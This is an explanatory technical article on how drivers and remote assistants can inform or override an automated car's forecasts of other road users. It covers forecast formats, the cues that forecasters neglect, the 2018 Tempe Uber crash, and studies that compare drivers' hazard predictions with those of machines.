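# Human-in-the-loop scene prediction for automated driving: when drivers should override or inform a machine's forecasts

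## What the machine forecasts and where a driver can step in

An automated driving system is the software and sensors that steer, brake and accelerate a car through traffic. It has to allow for what other road users may do next, such as a nearby car changing lanes or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, so it continually forecasts how they will move over the next few seconds and assigns probabilities to the possibilities. This forecast is called a scene prediction, and the car whose system makes it is called the ego vehicle.

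People also forecast traffic, sometimes from better evidence than the system has. Someone in the driver's seat, or a remote assistant watching through the car's cameras, may notice a contextual cue, such as a sign, a gesture or a lane that ends. A contextual cue is anything beyond an object's position and motion that bears on what it will do. The person can override the system by steering, braking or accelerating in its place, or inform it by passing on their forecast and letting the system choose the manoeuvre. Human-in-the-loop scene prediction covers both options and the question of when to do neither.

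### One pass through the system

Engineers usually split automated driving into perception, prediction, planning and control. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's system as modular in this way and Tesla's as an end-to-end learned model that works from camera images. The difference matters to anyone designing a way for people to contribute forecasts, because a person can correct a machine's forecast only if the system represents it in a separate, editable form.

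Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) into a list of objects, with a bounding box, position, speed, acceleration and heading for each. A tracker might refresh this list ten times a second. In *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks*, Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018) at Uber's self-driving group started from such a list and added a detailed map of lanes, lane directions and crosswalks.

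Prediction estimates how each object will move. The simplest method assumes that a vehicle will keep moving much as it is now. This works over short periods but becomes less accurate further ahead, because it ignores the road, the traffic rules and other road users. Learned forecasters use more information: past tracks, often a map, sometimes raw sensor data, and in many designs the movements of neighbouring vehicles.

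The planner then discards paths that would bring the ego vehicle into conflict with the forecast positions and chooses among the rest. *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level* (Wang, Weisswange and colleagues, 2021) describes a highway example, the "intelligent Traffic Flow Assistant" (iTFA), which had earlier driven on public highways as partial automation. iTFA combines its forecasts for single vehicles into whole future scenes, each with a probability. Those probabilities depend on what the ego vehicle does, because a neighbour is more likely to move over if the ego vehicle seems to be making room. For the most likely scenes, the planner calculates a trajectory that balances distance to other vehicles, departure from the desired speed, and jerk (abrupt change in acceleration). It selects the trajectory with the best combination of scene probability and performance on those three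 measures, and the control stage turns that into steering, throttle and brake commands. The loop then repeats with new sensor data.

### What a forecast looks like

Take a car doing 10 metres per second, 20 metres short of a junction, with no indicator on. With made-up numbers, a forecast of its next six seconds might look like this:

| Path | Position after six seconds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
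| Turns right | 30 m ahead, 10 m to the right | 0.45 |
| Goes straight on | 60 m ahead | 0.40 |
| Stops at the line | 20 m ahead | 0.15 |

The probabilities of the paths sum to 1. In Cui and colleagues' network, each path is a list of positions, one pair of coordinates per time step, with one probability for the whole path. Three paths over six seconds at ten steps a second come to 363 numbers for this one car.

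A single best guess can give the planner a position where no driver would go. Averaging the three rows by probability puts the car 40.5 metres ahead and 4.5 metres to the right, which is roughly on the pavement past the corner. A model restricted to a single path tends to make this mistake. Cui and colleagues illustrate it at a junction, where the single path ran between the turn and the straight line. They also show how quickly a forecast can change. As their example vehicle approached, the model gave a right turn a slightly higher probability than going straight. Three time steps later the vehicle was still going straight, and the probability of the turn had dropped sharply. A person who wants to add information therefore has to do so early, before the other vehicle's motion shows where it is going.

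The probabilities attached to forecast paths are less reliable than they look. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that many current forecasters generate 64 candidate paths for a vehicle and then cut them to five or six, because a planner working in real time cannot handle more. For each recorded example, training rewards only the candidate closest to what the vehicle did, which keeps the candidates diverse but also splits a single manoeuvre into many near-copies. Suppose eight near-copies of "straight on" have a probability of 0.06 each and a single right turn has 0.20. Going straight is more likely, at 0.48 in all, but the right turn ranks first, and keeping only the few highest-ranked paths may discard most of the probability. Wu and colleagues propose merging neighbouring paths or re-estimating their probabilities before the cut. Passing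 every path to the planner would not solve the problem, since many unlikely paths can make a car brake abruptly in ordinary traffic.

A forecast can also be a named manoeuvre, such as "changes lane to the left", or a grid of the road with an estimate of how likely each cell is to be occupied at each future moment. Abdel Madjid and colleagues note that the grid method can work without tracking individual vehicles. If a driver says "That truck is coming over", the remark translates directly into a manoeuvre forecast, but there is no obvious way to apply it to a grid that doesn't identify individual vehicles.

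Planners also differ in how much of the forecast they use. *CoPlanner* (2025) contrasts two designs. A conventional planner minimises cost against one expected future. A branching planner keeps a common opening stretch, after which the possible futures diverge, and looks for a plan that does well on average across them. At the junction above, a conventional planner committed to the top row would ignore the possibility of the car going straight on, at 0.40. A branching planner would still take that path into account when choosing what the ego vehicle does before the futures diverge. A driver's warning about an unlikely event therefore matters more with a conventional planner, which would otherwise ignore the event.

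### Four levels at which a person can cooperate

Wang and colleagues sort cooperation between driver and system by the stage at which the person contributes.

At the perception level, the person tells the system what something is. In a concept named ORIAS, the driver labels an object by voice when the system could not recognise it. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hybrid Eyes* that this works only if the software can detect when it has failed to classify an object, and recognition software often can't.

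At the prediction level, the driver tells the system what a road user will do, and the system works out how to respond. For example, when a car has just parked at the roadside, the driver might expect someone to open a door and climb out into the road, which the system may not have predicted.

In plan-level cooperation, the driver's choice comes one stage later. In Conduct-by-Wire, for instance, the driver picks a manoeuvre and the automation carries it out. Wang and colleagues (2021) point out that the manoeuvres on offer may not match the driver's reason for stepping in. A driver worried about a merging vehicle wants the car to take that vehicle into account, which doesn't necessarily mean changing lanes.

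At the control level, the driver and the system both act on the car's motion, for example through a steering wheel that transmits each one's input to the other. This level also includes the driver taking over the steering completely.

Drivers inform the machine at the perception and prediction levels and override it at the control level. Plan-level cooperation falls between the two, because the driver chooses the manoeuvre but the system still steers. For judging errors, it is closer to an override, because better forecasting by the machine won't necessarily make up for a bad choice of manoeuvre.

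### Who must watch and who must act

How much any of this can help depends on whether the person is watching the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the usual vocabulary, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The levels describe the roles that the design assigns to the person and the machine, not how well either performs them. A driver who neglects the road at a level that requires watching it therefore still has the driver's role.

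At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and act whenever the system doesn't respond properly. PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". A driver who has flagged a hazard to the system must still be ready to brake for it.

At Level 3 the system drives and monitors the road. The person may look away but must resume control when the system issues a takeover request, which SAE International calls a "request to intervene". SAE also expects the person to respond to evident vehicle faults, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side. A wrong forecast gives no such physical sign. If the system misjudges the scene and issues no takeover request, the result is a silent failure, in which a person who is allowed to be reading may not know there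 is anything to correct.

At Level 4, the system monitors the road, drives, and brings the car to a safe state if something goes wrong, all within the conditions its designers specified. Anyone in the car is a passenger, and safety is not supposed to depend on them. Passengers may still have reasons to share a forecast with the system, since a safe car can brake late and unpleasantly.

For driverless Level 4 cars, the standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, a distinction close to the one between informing and overriding. In remote assistance, a person gives the system information or advice while it keeps driving, whereas in remote driving the person steers or brakes in real time. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and an assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag. This is help at the perception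 level, although the assistant also tells the car to proceed. In another example, the assistant draws a new path around roadworks, which is help at the plan level. In both cases assistance begins when the car meets a situation it cannot manage, so this kind of help offers little protection against silent failures, where the system has not registered any difficulty.

### A truck in a lane that is about to end

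Both papers from Honda's research institute use the same highway scenario. The ego vehicle is travelling at a steady speed, and ahead to its right a slow truck is in a merging lane that will soon end. The scenario is simple enough to illustrate most of the argument about human forecasts.

The system assigns a high probability to the truck going straight on. iTFA's models detect patterns typical of overtaking, such as a fast car closing on a much slower one with a gap in the neighbouring lane, and the truck fits none of them. The driver has seen the truck come off the entrance ramp and can see the lane ending, so expects a cut-in (a move into the ego vehicle's lane ahead of it) even if the gap is small.

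This limitation is specific to iTFA's design. Wang and colleagues state in *Hybrid Eyes* that iTFA uses neither merge signs nor map information. A forecaster with a good lane map might well predict that the truck will move over, in which case the driver would have nothing to add. The example represents any case in which the driver has a relevant cue that the machine lacks or gives too little weight.

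The cue's value depends on how early it comes. If the ego vehicle has to slow by 8 m/s to fall in behind the truck, it can brake gently at 1 m/s² over eight seconds or hard at 4 m/s² over two seconds.

The driver can leave the machine alone, inform it or override it. Each choice can lead to a miss, where a hazard appears that nobody forecast or prepared for, or a false alarm, where the car reacts to a hazard that never appears.

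| Option | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine alone | The truck moves over and the system brakes late and hard | In the reverse case, the system slows for a cut-in that the driver could see was not coming |
| Inform | The warning comes too late or attaches to the wrong vehicle, and the truck moves over anyway | The truck stays where it is, and the ego vehicle slows or changes lane for nothing |
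| Override | Busy with the truck, the driver overlooks a car in the next lane; or the driver speeds up, wrongly sure that the truck will stay put | The driver brakes or swerves for a truck that stays where it is |

Wang and colleagues' prototype lets a driver flag the truck as about to cut in, but the system still chooses the manoeuvre. This protects against one kind of error, since the driver doesn't have to judge whether the left lane is free. Wang and colleagues go too far, though, in arguing that it prevents driver input from compromising safety. If the flag is wrong, the planner works from a false scene, and slowing for a truck that stays in its lane can surprise the car behind.

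## Finding the cues the machine under-weights

A driver can improve the machine's forecasts only where the machine goes wrong and the driver doesn't, so a designer has to start by finding the cues that the machine neglects. The reason for the neglect matters too. Suppose the system forecasts that the truck in the ending lane will go straight on, and the truck then moves over. Any of these may have happened:

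- A van hid the end of the lane from every sensor.
- The cameras recorded the merge sign, but the object list has no field for signs.
- The list included the sign, but the training data held too few such merges for the predictor to learn what the sign means.
- A rule in the software ruled out any forecast in which a vehicle crosses a solid line.
- The predictor gave the cut-in a probability of 0.06, and the planner ignored everything below 0.10.

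The driver sees the same late braking in each case, but more training data would directly help only with the shortage of merges. The other failures need a better view, a new field, a deleted rule or a different planner.

### Cues that no sensor picks up

*SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecaster designed for rare and dangerous situations. It was tested on nuScenes, a public collection of about 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The forecaster still failed when a hazard, such as an obstacle or an abruptly braking vehicle, was hidden from view. It had only recent motion to go on, so it predicted that the vehicle would continue at a nearly constant speed, but the real vehicle made an emergency stop.

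Changing the predictor cannot recover a cue that never reached it. Rao and colleagues suggest getting such cues by radio from other vehicles that have a clear view. A driver may not help much in these cases, because whatever blocks the cameras often blocks the driver's view too.

To check whether a sensing problem caused a hard-braking event, an engineer can replay the log and find the first frame in which any sensor registered the hazard. If that frame comes after the last moment when gentle braking would have been enough, the problem lies in sensing. The engineer can't identify the cause from the constant-speed forecast alone, because a predictor that ignores a visible cue may produce the same forecast.

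### Cues lost when the scene becomes boxes, speeds and lanes

Many forecasting models never receive the camera images. The model in *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Rao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) receives the position, speed and heading of each road user over the past few seconds, plus a fixed map. These inputs leave out a flashing indicator, a cyclist's glance over the shoulder and a police officer's raised hand, even when the cameras recorded them clearly.

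This limits how accurate the forecaster can be. Two cars might approach the same junction at the same speed, one facing a red light and the other a green one. If the input doesn't include the colour of the light, the two inputs are identical, so the forecaster has to produce the same forecast for both. If half of such cars stop, its best forecast is a 0.5 probability of stopping each time, however long it trains.

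SAIL also failed in this way at open junctions with little surrounding traffic and no signal information in its input. In one case it forecast that a car would drive on, but the car stopped at the line. In another it failed to predict that a car would stop behind the vehicle ahead. Rao and colleagues propose that traffic lights broadcast their state by radio. Where the light is already in a camera's view, it may be easier to recognise the light's colour and add it to the object list. A driver watching the road can also see the light, so human input is more promising here than when the view is blocked.

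An engineer can look for lost cues by searching the logs for pairs of scenes with nearly identical object lists but different outcomes, then watching the video to see what differed. The engineer can also ask people to forecast once from the video and once from an animation of the boxes. If they do worse with the animation, the object list is missing something useful.

### Cues too rare to affect the average error

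A cue can be present in the input and still have almost no effect on training. Benchmarks usually measure error as the distance between the forecast path and the real one, averaged over the path and then over all scenes. Suppose a merge sign decides what happens in one scene in 1,000, and a forecaster that uses the sign has an error of 1 metre in every scene. If ignoring the sign raises the error in that one scene to 10 metres, the average over all scenes rises by only 9 millimetres.

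| | Calculation over 1,000 scenes | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the sign | (999 × 1 + 1 × 10) / 1,000 | 1.009 m |
| Uses the sign | (1,000 × 1) / 1,000 | 1.000 m |

Learning the sign improves the average by 9 millimetres, which is too little to show up in an ordinary comparison. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, trained a forecaster called QEANet five times with different random seeds. Its average error was 1.053 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.010 metres, or 10 millimetres, between runs, so the benefit of the sign would be smaller than the typical variation between seeds.

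The training process has the same weakness, because it adjusts the model to reduce average loss. Reducing the error in every ordinary scene by 1 centimetre removes 9.99 metres of error per 1,000 scenes, while learning the sign removes 9 metres. If the model can't do both, training favours the small improvement in ordinary scenes. Yet if a scene lasts ten seconds, a driver would meet the sign about once every 2.8 hours.

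A forecaster's average error can hide much larger errors in its worst cases. SAIL and another forecaster, LAformer, tied at an average error of 2.42 metres over the full nuScenes set. This is the error at the end of a six-second forecast, counting only the closest of five forecast paths. In each model's own worst 1% of cases, the error was 17.21 metres for SAIL and 19.03 for LAformer. Those cases contribute only about 7% of SAIL's total error, so even halving the error in them would lower its average by less than 4%.

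Showing the model rare cases more often can improve its forecasts for them but make it worse at common ones. In Rao and colleagues' comparison on a pedestrian dataset, one such method, resampling, lowered the final error in the hardest 1% of cases from 2.54 to 2.17 metres but raised it from 0.26 to 0.41 metres outside the hardest 5%. The overall average error also got worse. SAIL handled this trade-off better on nuScenes. Its final error was lower than that of its closest rivals in both the harder and easier groups, although its average error along the path was slightly worse in the easier group.

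The hardest scenes to forecast are usually not the most dangerous, so a search for large errors can't be relied on to find both. Rao and colleagues compared the 5% of nuScenes validation samples with the largest forecast errors and the 5% with the highest collision risk, calculated from time to collision (the seconds until impact if speeds and paths stay the same). Only 1.4% of the samples in either group were in both, less than the roughly 2.6% expected by chance. One reason may be that steady driving close behind another car is risky but easy to forecast.

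A team looking for neglected cues should therefore tag scenes by the cue itself, such as an ending lane or a person beside a parked car, and report the error for each tag. This takes a lot of data. If a cue appears in one scene in 1,000, a test set of 10,000 scenes contains about ten examples, which is enough to notice a gross failure but not to measure a modest improvement.

### Possibilities that a rule excludes

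Designers sometimes build traffic rules into a predictor to reduce the number of futures it must evaluate. Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe this benefit but point out that drivers speed, change lanes across solid lines, turn from the wrong lane and run red lights. If a rule assigns such a move zero probability, even a strong cue can't raise it, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

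The clearest example is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, an Uber test vehicle under automated control struck a woman walking across a road at night. The road was dry and lit by street lights. Other coverage identifies the woman as Elaine Herzberg and reports that she was pushing a bicycle.

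Fortune (2019) reports that the radar first observed her about 5.6 seconds before impact, before she had entered the vehicle's lane. But she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Streetsblog (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The system therefore never predicted that she was a pedestrian crossing the road.

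The system also kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, which made this worse. According to *Blind Spot*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, it reset its tracking at each change and so failed to recognise that she was moving into the car's path. However, *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, from Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes the NTSB's finding that the system "continued to track the pedestrian until the crash". Both accounts can be true if the system kept detecting her but discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed, because it could not work out her direction of travel from a single position.

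If the system had kept the pedestrian's past positions, extending her motion might have put her in the vehicle's lane, even without any concept of jaywalking. Leaving out jaywalking was a serious design error, but it probably doesn't explain the failed forecast alone. By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what it was designed to handle. Fortune reports that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that the available sensor data would have been enough to start braking earlier.

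Engineers can find excluded possibilities before a crash by pairing every type of object with every type of location and checking which movements the predictor allows for each pair. For the system in the Tempe crash, the pair "pedestrian, no crosswalk" would have had no allowed movements. Engineers can also change an object's label halfway through a recorded track and check that the forecast stays continuous.

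The choice of score also matters. Negative log-likelihood penalises a forecaster according to the probability it gave to what happened. The penalty is 0.9 for a probability of 0.40, 4.6 for 0.01, and infinite for zero. A single jaywalker in the test data would expose the gap, unless the scoring software caps the penalty.

### Forecasts that the planner ignores

Sometimes the predictor forecasts the cut-in but assigns it a probability too low to influence the planner, or ranks it so far down the list that the path is dropped before planning begins.

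Standard benchmarks are poor at catching this because they score only the closest of several paths. If the fifth path on the list matches what happened, the forecaster gets full credit, even if it gave that path a probability of 0.01. Shortening the list exposes the problem. When Jost and colleagues scored LAformer on five paths instead of ten, the average error of its closest path rose 69%, from 0.948 to 1.604 metres, because LAformer had often produced a good path but ranked it too low. QEANet's error rose 14%.

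Engineers can detect the problem in a working car only if the log contains the full list of forecasts, the shorter list that reached the planner, and the plan. When the car fails to prepare for a hazard, they can then check whether the predictor never forecast it, the forecast was cut before reaching the planner, or the planner received it but didn't act on it. If the forecast was cut because of a badly set threshold, changing the threshold would be a more direct fix than retraining the predictor to recognise more cues.

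### Measuring what a forecaster relies on

Logs show that a forecast was wrong, but not which inputs produced it. Shapley attribution can help identify those inputs by dividing the change in forecast error among the road users around the vehicle whose path the system is forecasting. The method comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members.

In the truck example, a slow car is in front of the truck and a van is behind it. An analyst runs the forecaster four times, changing which neighbouring vehicles are hidden from it. The errors below are invented.

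| Neighbours visible | Forecast error |
|---|---|
| Neither | 6 m |
| Car only | 4 m |
| Van only | 6 m |
| Both | 3 m |

The analyst then adds the neighbours one at a time, in every possible order. Adding the car first reduces the error from 6 metres to 4, and adding the van next reduces it to 3. Adding the van first leaves the error at 6 metres, and adding the car next reduces it to 3. Averaged over the two orders, the car changes the error by −2.5 metres and the van by −0.5. These values add up to −3, the difference between hiding both neighbours and showing both.

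For n neighbours, the value for neighbour i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S ranges over every group of neighbours that excludes i, |S| is the group's size, and v(S) is the error when the forecaster receives only that group. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly that group comes before i. With 24 neighbours there are nearly 17 million groups, so analysts usually sample some of the orders.

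Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues were the first to apply the method to path forecasting, in *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021). To remove a neighbour, they cut its connection to the target inside the model. For each scene, they recorded the contribution of the most influential neighbour. As a check, they also inserted random road users from other times or scenes, who could not have affected the target.

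On nuScenes and two other common benchmarks, real neighbours contributed almost nothing to the forecasts, about as little as the random ones. The models relied on the target's own past motion. Trajectron++, a leading model at the time, had the same average error on nuScenes, 0.49, with and without information about neighbours. This was surprising because the models' developers had credited part of their success to reasoning about interactions.

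The same models did use neighbours when Makansi and colleagues trained them on player movements from professional basketball. Without the other players and the ball, Trajectron++'s average error rose from 4.86 to 6.62 in that dataset's units. The models could therefore learn interactions, but doing so would have done little to reduce their error on the traffic benchmarks, as expected when such cues are rare. A low score does not prove that a neighbour had no influence on the target, since the model may have failed to learn that influence. If the analyst already knows that the neighbour mattered, a score near zero indicates a fault in the model.

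Newer forecasters do respond to their neighbours, but not reliably. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost and colleagues studied two models on nuScenes and three on Waymo's public driving data. They call a neighbour a "Super Agent" if it improved the forecast and a "Confounding Agent" if it made the forecast worse. They then compared the error with all neighbours, with only the helpful ones, and with none:

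| Forecaster | Data | All neighbours | Helpful only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 m | 0.961 m | 1.116 m |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 m | 0.882 m | 1.024 m |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 m | 0.695 m | 0.893 m |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 m | 0.667 m | 0.841 m |
| BeTop | Waymo, two vehicles at once | 0.988 m | 0.912 m | 1.221 m |

The two datasets use different scoring rules, so only comparisons within a row are fair. For QEANet, neighbours overall reduced the error by 0.063 metres, and removing the harmful ones reduced it by a further 0.092. For MTR and EDA, neighbours overall helped a lot, and the harmful ones made hardly any difference. Jost and colleagues write that harmful neighbours often cancel out the helpful ones, but their figures support this mainly for nuScenes.

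The "helpful only" column also overstates the benefit of filtering. An analyst can identify the helpful neighbours only after seeing what the target did, which a car on the road can't do when it makes its forecast. Even if neighbours shifted the forecast at random, some shifts would be in the right direction, and keeping only those would lower the error.

A more worrying result for safety is that when Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times on the same data, the five versions disagreed about which neighbours were helpful almost as much as random labels would. A single trained version was consistent with itself. So a list of cues that the machine neglects may apply only to the version the team tested, and routine retraining could change which cues it neglects without visibly changing its average error.

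They also compared MTR's behaviour with human judgements of which neighbours had influenced the recorded driving. The neighbours that people marked as influential were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast. Removing them changed MTR's error by 61.7%, against 12.7% for removing the others. MTR responds more strongly to the road users that people judged influential, but this response often doesn't improve the forecast.

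A filter that limits the amount of information about neighbours slightly improved most of the models. MTR's error fell from 0.673 to 0.664 metres in the main test, while LAformer's rose. The filter did not make separately trained versions agree, and it did not increase the number of influential neighbours that improved the forecast.

Attribution can only score inputs that the forecaster receives, so it cannot score a traffic light missing from the object list or a child hidden behind a van. It is suited to checking whether the forecaster uses a cue it does receive.

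### What camera-and-language models change

Some newer driving models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo and Waymo's EMMA, take camera images directly and use a language model also trained on large amounts of general text and pictures. They are appealing because they can detect the raised hand or the merge sign, and may interpret it correctly without many training examples from the road.

*KEPT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows unusually directly how one of these models fails. The model receives seven frames from a forward-facing camera, taken over about three seconds. It looks up similar recorded scenes, and a written prompt lists what it should consider before it produces a path for the ego vehicle over the next three seconds. Since the output is that path, the model's forecast of other road users is visible only in how the path responds to them.

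The developers describe three failures. At a T-junction, KEPT did not slow down for a car trying to merge from a side road on the left. Behind a slow vehicle, it stayed in its lane where moving right early might have been safer. At an irregular junction with a bus stopped ahead, it produced a path that never left the starting point, although the human driver had turned left safely. After the developers rewrote the considerations in the prompt for each scene, KEPT slowed for the merging car, changed lanes and made the left turn.

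This is good evidence that KEPT could respond to these situations when the prompt directed it to. Evidently, a cue can be visible in the image and within the model's abilities but still have too little effect. The results are only weak evidence that better prompts make KEPT safer, because Wang and colleagues wrote each new prompt after they knew what had gone wrong and what the human driver had done, and they report no test of the revised prompts on new scenes. A prompt that encourages a left turn past a stopped bus at one junction could be dangerous at the next.

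More information did not always help KEPT, either. Without data on the car's own motion, its collision rate in tests on recorded drives was 0.26% with no similar scenes to consult, 0.21% with two and 0.35% with four. Speed was a further obstacle. The versions that the developers timed took between 7 and 14 seconds on average to produce a three-second path, so the period it covered would be over before the answer arrived. A faster system would remove that problem, but the causes of under-weighting respond differently to the change of design:

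| Cause | What reading the images can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Never sensed | Nothing, if the view is blocked | Hidden hazards |
| Lost in the object list | Signs, gestures and lights become available | Detail lost to low resolution or few frames; at two frames a second, an indicator flashing twice a second can look permanently off |
| Too rare in training | General knowledge may stand in for missing examples | Training on driving data still consists mostly of routine scenes |
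| Excluded by a rule | The model may need no fixed list of objects and permitted movements | Instructions and safety constraints that people write can exclude things too |
| Ignored by the planner | A single model may have no separate threshold | The model may still give the event too little weight, with no probability for an engineer to inspect |

The biggest gain is in cues that the object list used to discard, where a watching driver had an obvious advantage. As these models improve, a driver's remark that a light is red or a lane is ending will add less. Drivers can still help with blocked views and with cues that are visible in the image but have too little influence on the chosen path. KEPT failed at the T-junction because a visible cue had too little influence, and a short written instruction was enough to change the result.

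## Checking what a driver forecasts better, and worse

In the example of the truck in the ending lane, the driver reads the cue correctly. Drivers can also misread a cue they notice, so a designer needs to know how good their forecasts are. Psychologists have a test for this, but they developed it to compare drivers with each other, not with machines.

### Stopping the clip before the hazard

In a hazard-prediction test, the viewer watches traffic filmed from the driver's position until the screen cuts to black, then says what happens next. In *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers*, Crundall (2016) cut most of his clips just before a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a vehicle cutting into the lane. Viewers named the source of the hazard, said where it was and predicted what it would do, for up to two points per answer.

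An older kind of test, part of the UK driving test since 2002, times how quickly the viewer presses a button after spotting a hazard. A fast press may come from skill or from nervousness, and the examiner can't tell what the person was reacting to. *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026) explains that asking for a forecast avoids both problems. It also explains that the screen has to go black because a frozen picture gives everyone time to search for the cue, and tests that used one failed to separate novices from experienced drivers.

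Crundall ran three experiments. The scores are percentages of the available points, so they include partial credit.

| What varied | Drivers | Mean years since driving test (novice / experienced) | Novice score | Experienced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of clip | 30 | 2.1 / 3.7 | 54.1% | 77.8% |
| Moment of the blackout | 42 | 1.8 / 6.4 | 69.5% | 79.9% |
| Visible or hidden hazard | 30 | 0.9 / 3.4 | 59.6% | 81.6% |

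The experienced drivers scored higher each time, but all the participants were university students, and the "experienced" ones had been driving for only a few years. The largest difference in experience came with the smallest difference in score, so the choice of clips probably affects the scores a good deal too.

For an automated car, the most useful result is that scores fell when the clip blacked out earlier. The average score was 88.1% when the clip ran until just before the hazard, 79.1% when it stopped about 0.8 seconds earlier, and 56.9% when it stopped about 1.25 seconds earlier. The ego vehicle behind the merging truck needed eight seconds to brake gently. Crundall didn't test forecasts that far ahead, and an ending lane is visible for longer than a pedestrian's first step towards the kerb. Still, a high score on clips that stop at the last moment is poor evidence that a driver can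 warn the system in time.

The third experiment is more encouraging. Some of its hazards were visible before they became dangerous, and others were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked bus. Novices did much worse on the hidden hazards, while experienced drivers did about equally well on both kinds, evidently because they used the bus itself as a cue. So a driver can sometimes add something even when the view is blocked for both the driver and the cameras.

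But a viewer who expected a pedestrian behind every bus would also score well on those clips. Crundall included ten clips without a hazard in each experiment, and in the third he ended them at moments when a hazard seemed likely, such as when a car was waiting to pull out of a side road but never did. He reports how confident viewers were about these clips but not how often they wrongly predicted a hazard, which is the figure a designer would most want to see.

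Later studies mostly confirm that experience helps, but they differ on whether a timed test or a prediction test detects it better. *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests* (Ventsislavova and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 300 drivers in China, Spain and the UK. The prediction test separated experienced from inexperienced drivers, but the timed test did not. *A novel driving assessment combining hazard perception, hazard prediction and theory questions* (Crundall, Van Loon and colleagues, 2021) used computer-animated hazards to test 60 learners and 60 experienced drivers. Both types of test separated the groups, and according to Raftery and Wundersitz, the effect was larger in the timed test.

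*An online hazard prediction test* comes closer to the decision a driver faces in an automated car, because viewers first had to say whether the clip contained a hazard. Experienced drivers then chose the right outcome from four options more often than novices, but only if they had recognised that there was a hazard.

### People and chatbots on the same clips

None of these tests includes a machine. *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) compares drivers with machines directly, for pedestrians at night. It used 115 two-second dashcam clips from six cities and asked five licensed drivers and two general-purpose chatbots, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether a marked pedestrian was about to cross. The pedestrian crossed in 32 of the clips.

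| Forecaster | Accuracy | Crossings missed, of 32 | False alarms, of 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers (average of five) | 88.2% | about 5 | about 9 |
| ChatGPT | 79.1% | 11 | 13 |
| Gemini | 60.0% | 15 | 31 |

The counts of misses and false alarms follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Takken and You published. The drivers made fewer errors of both kinds, so their advantage did not come from saying "yes" more often. Accuracy alone would be misleading, since a forecaster that always answered "won't cross" would score 72.2%, well above Gemini.

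One clip from New York illustrates the drivers' advantage. All five drivers correctly predicted that a poorly lit pedestrian, briefly hidden by a lamppost, would cross, while Gemini did not. But ChatGPT did better than the drivers in Tokyo, where it got all 20 clips right, against their average of 87%. Only four of those pedestrians crossed, so a few lucky answers could account for much of the difference.

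This does not show that drivers forecast better than automated cars, because neither chatbot was built to predict traffic, and each worked through the clips in a single chat with one prompt. Takken and You cite a purpose-built crossing predictor that scored 89% and 93% on two collections of mostly daytime clips, but ranking it against the five drivers would require giving both the same clips. The clips also ended just as the crossing began, which leaves little time to brake.

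For cut-ins and merges, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, provide only indirect evidence. They trained three predictors on recorded traffic from two American highways and checked whether the forecasts reproduced what drivers do there. All three reproduced the basic pattern, in which the vehicle clearly ahead passes the merging point first. They had more trouble with courtesy lane changes, in which a driver on the highway moves over to let someone in, and with the gaps that drivers leave when they change lanes. A person who has often made room for a merging car may well anticipate a courtesy lane change, but the study did not test human forecasts.

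Neither study tested forecasts of cyclists. A team that wants to rely on drivers to forecast cut-ins or cyclists should therefore compare their forecasts with those of the predictor it plans to use, on clips that stop early enough for the car to respond.

### What drivers do worse

Drivers judge speed and distance less accurately than sensors do. One cue to an approaching car's speed is how fast its image grows, but this growth is much slower when the car is far away. For a car of width w, approaching at speed v from distance d, the angle it fills grows at roughly w × v / d². The image of a car 1.8 metres wide, closing at 20 m/s, grows by about 0.2 degrees per second at 100 metres but only 0.05 at 200 metres. Radar measures the closing speed directly. In hazard-prediction tests, drivers predict what will happen but don't estimate speed or distance, so a good score is no evidence that they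 can judge either. It therefore makes sense to ask the driver whether a truck will move over and let the machine calculate the gap.

A driver can also look closely at only one place at a time, while a car with sensors on every side can track all the road users around it at once. The tests don't show this weakness because their clips come from a forward-facing camera, so viewers never have to check a mirror. Takken and You also told their viewers which pedestrian to watch.

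Attention also fades over time. In Crundall's first experiment, scores averaged 68.8% on clips of about 24 seconds and 62.4% on clips of about 44 seconds. Most of the drop was among novices, although the statistical evidence for that difference was marginal. These viewers had nothing else to do and watched for less than a minute at a time, whereas someone supervising an automated car may have to watch for an hour.

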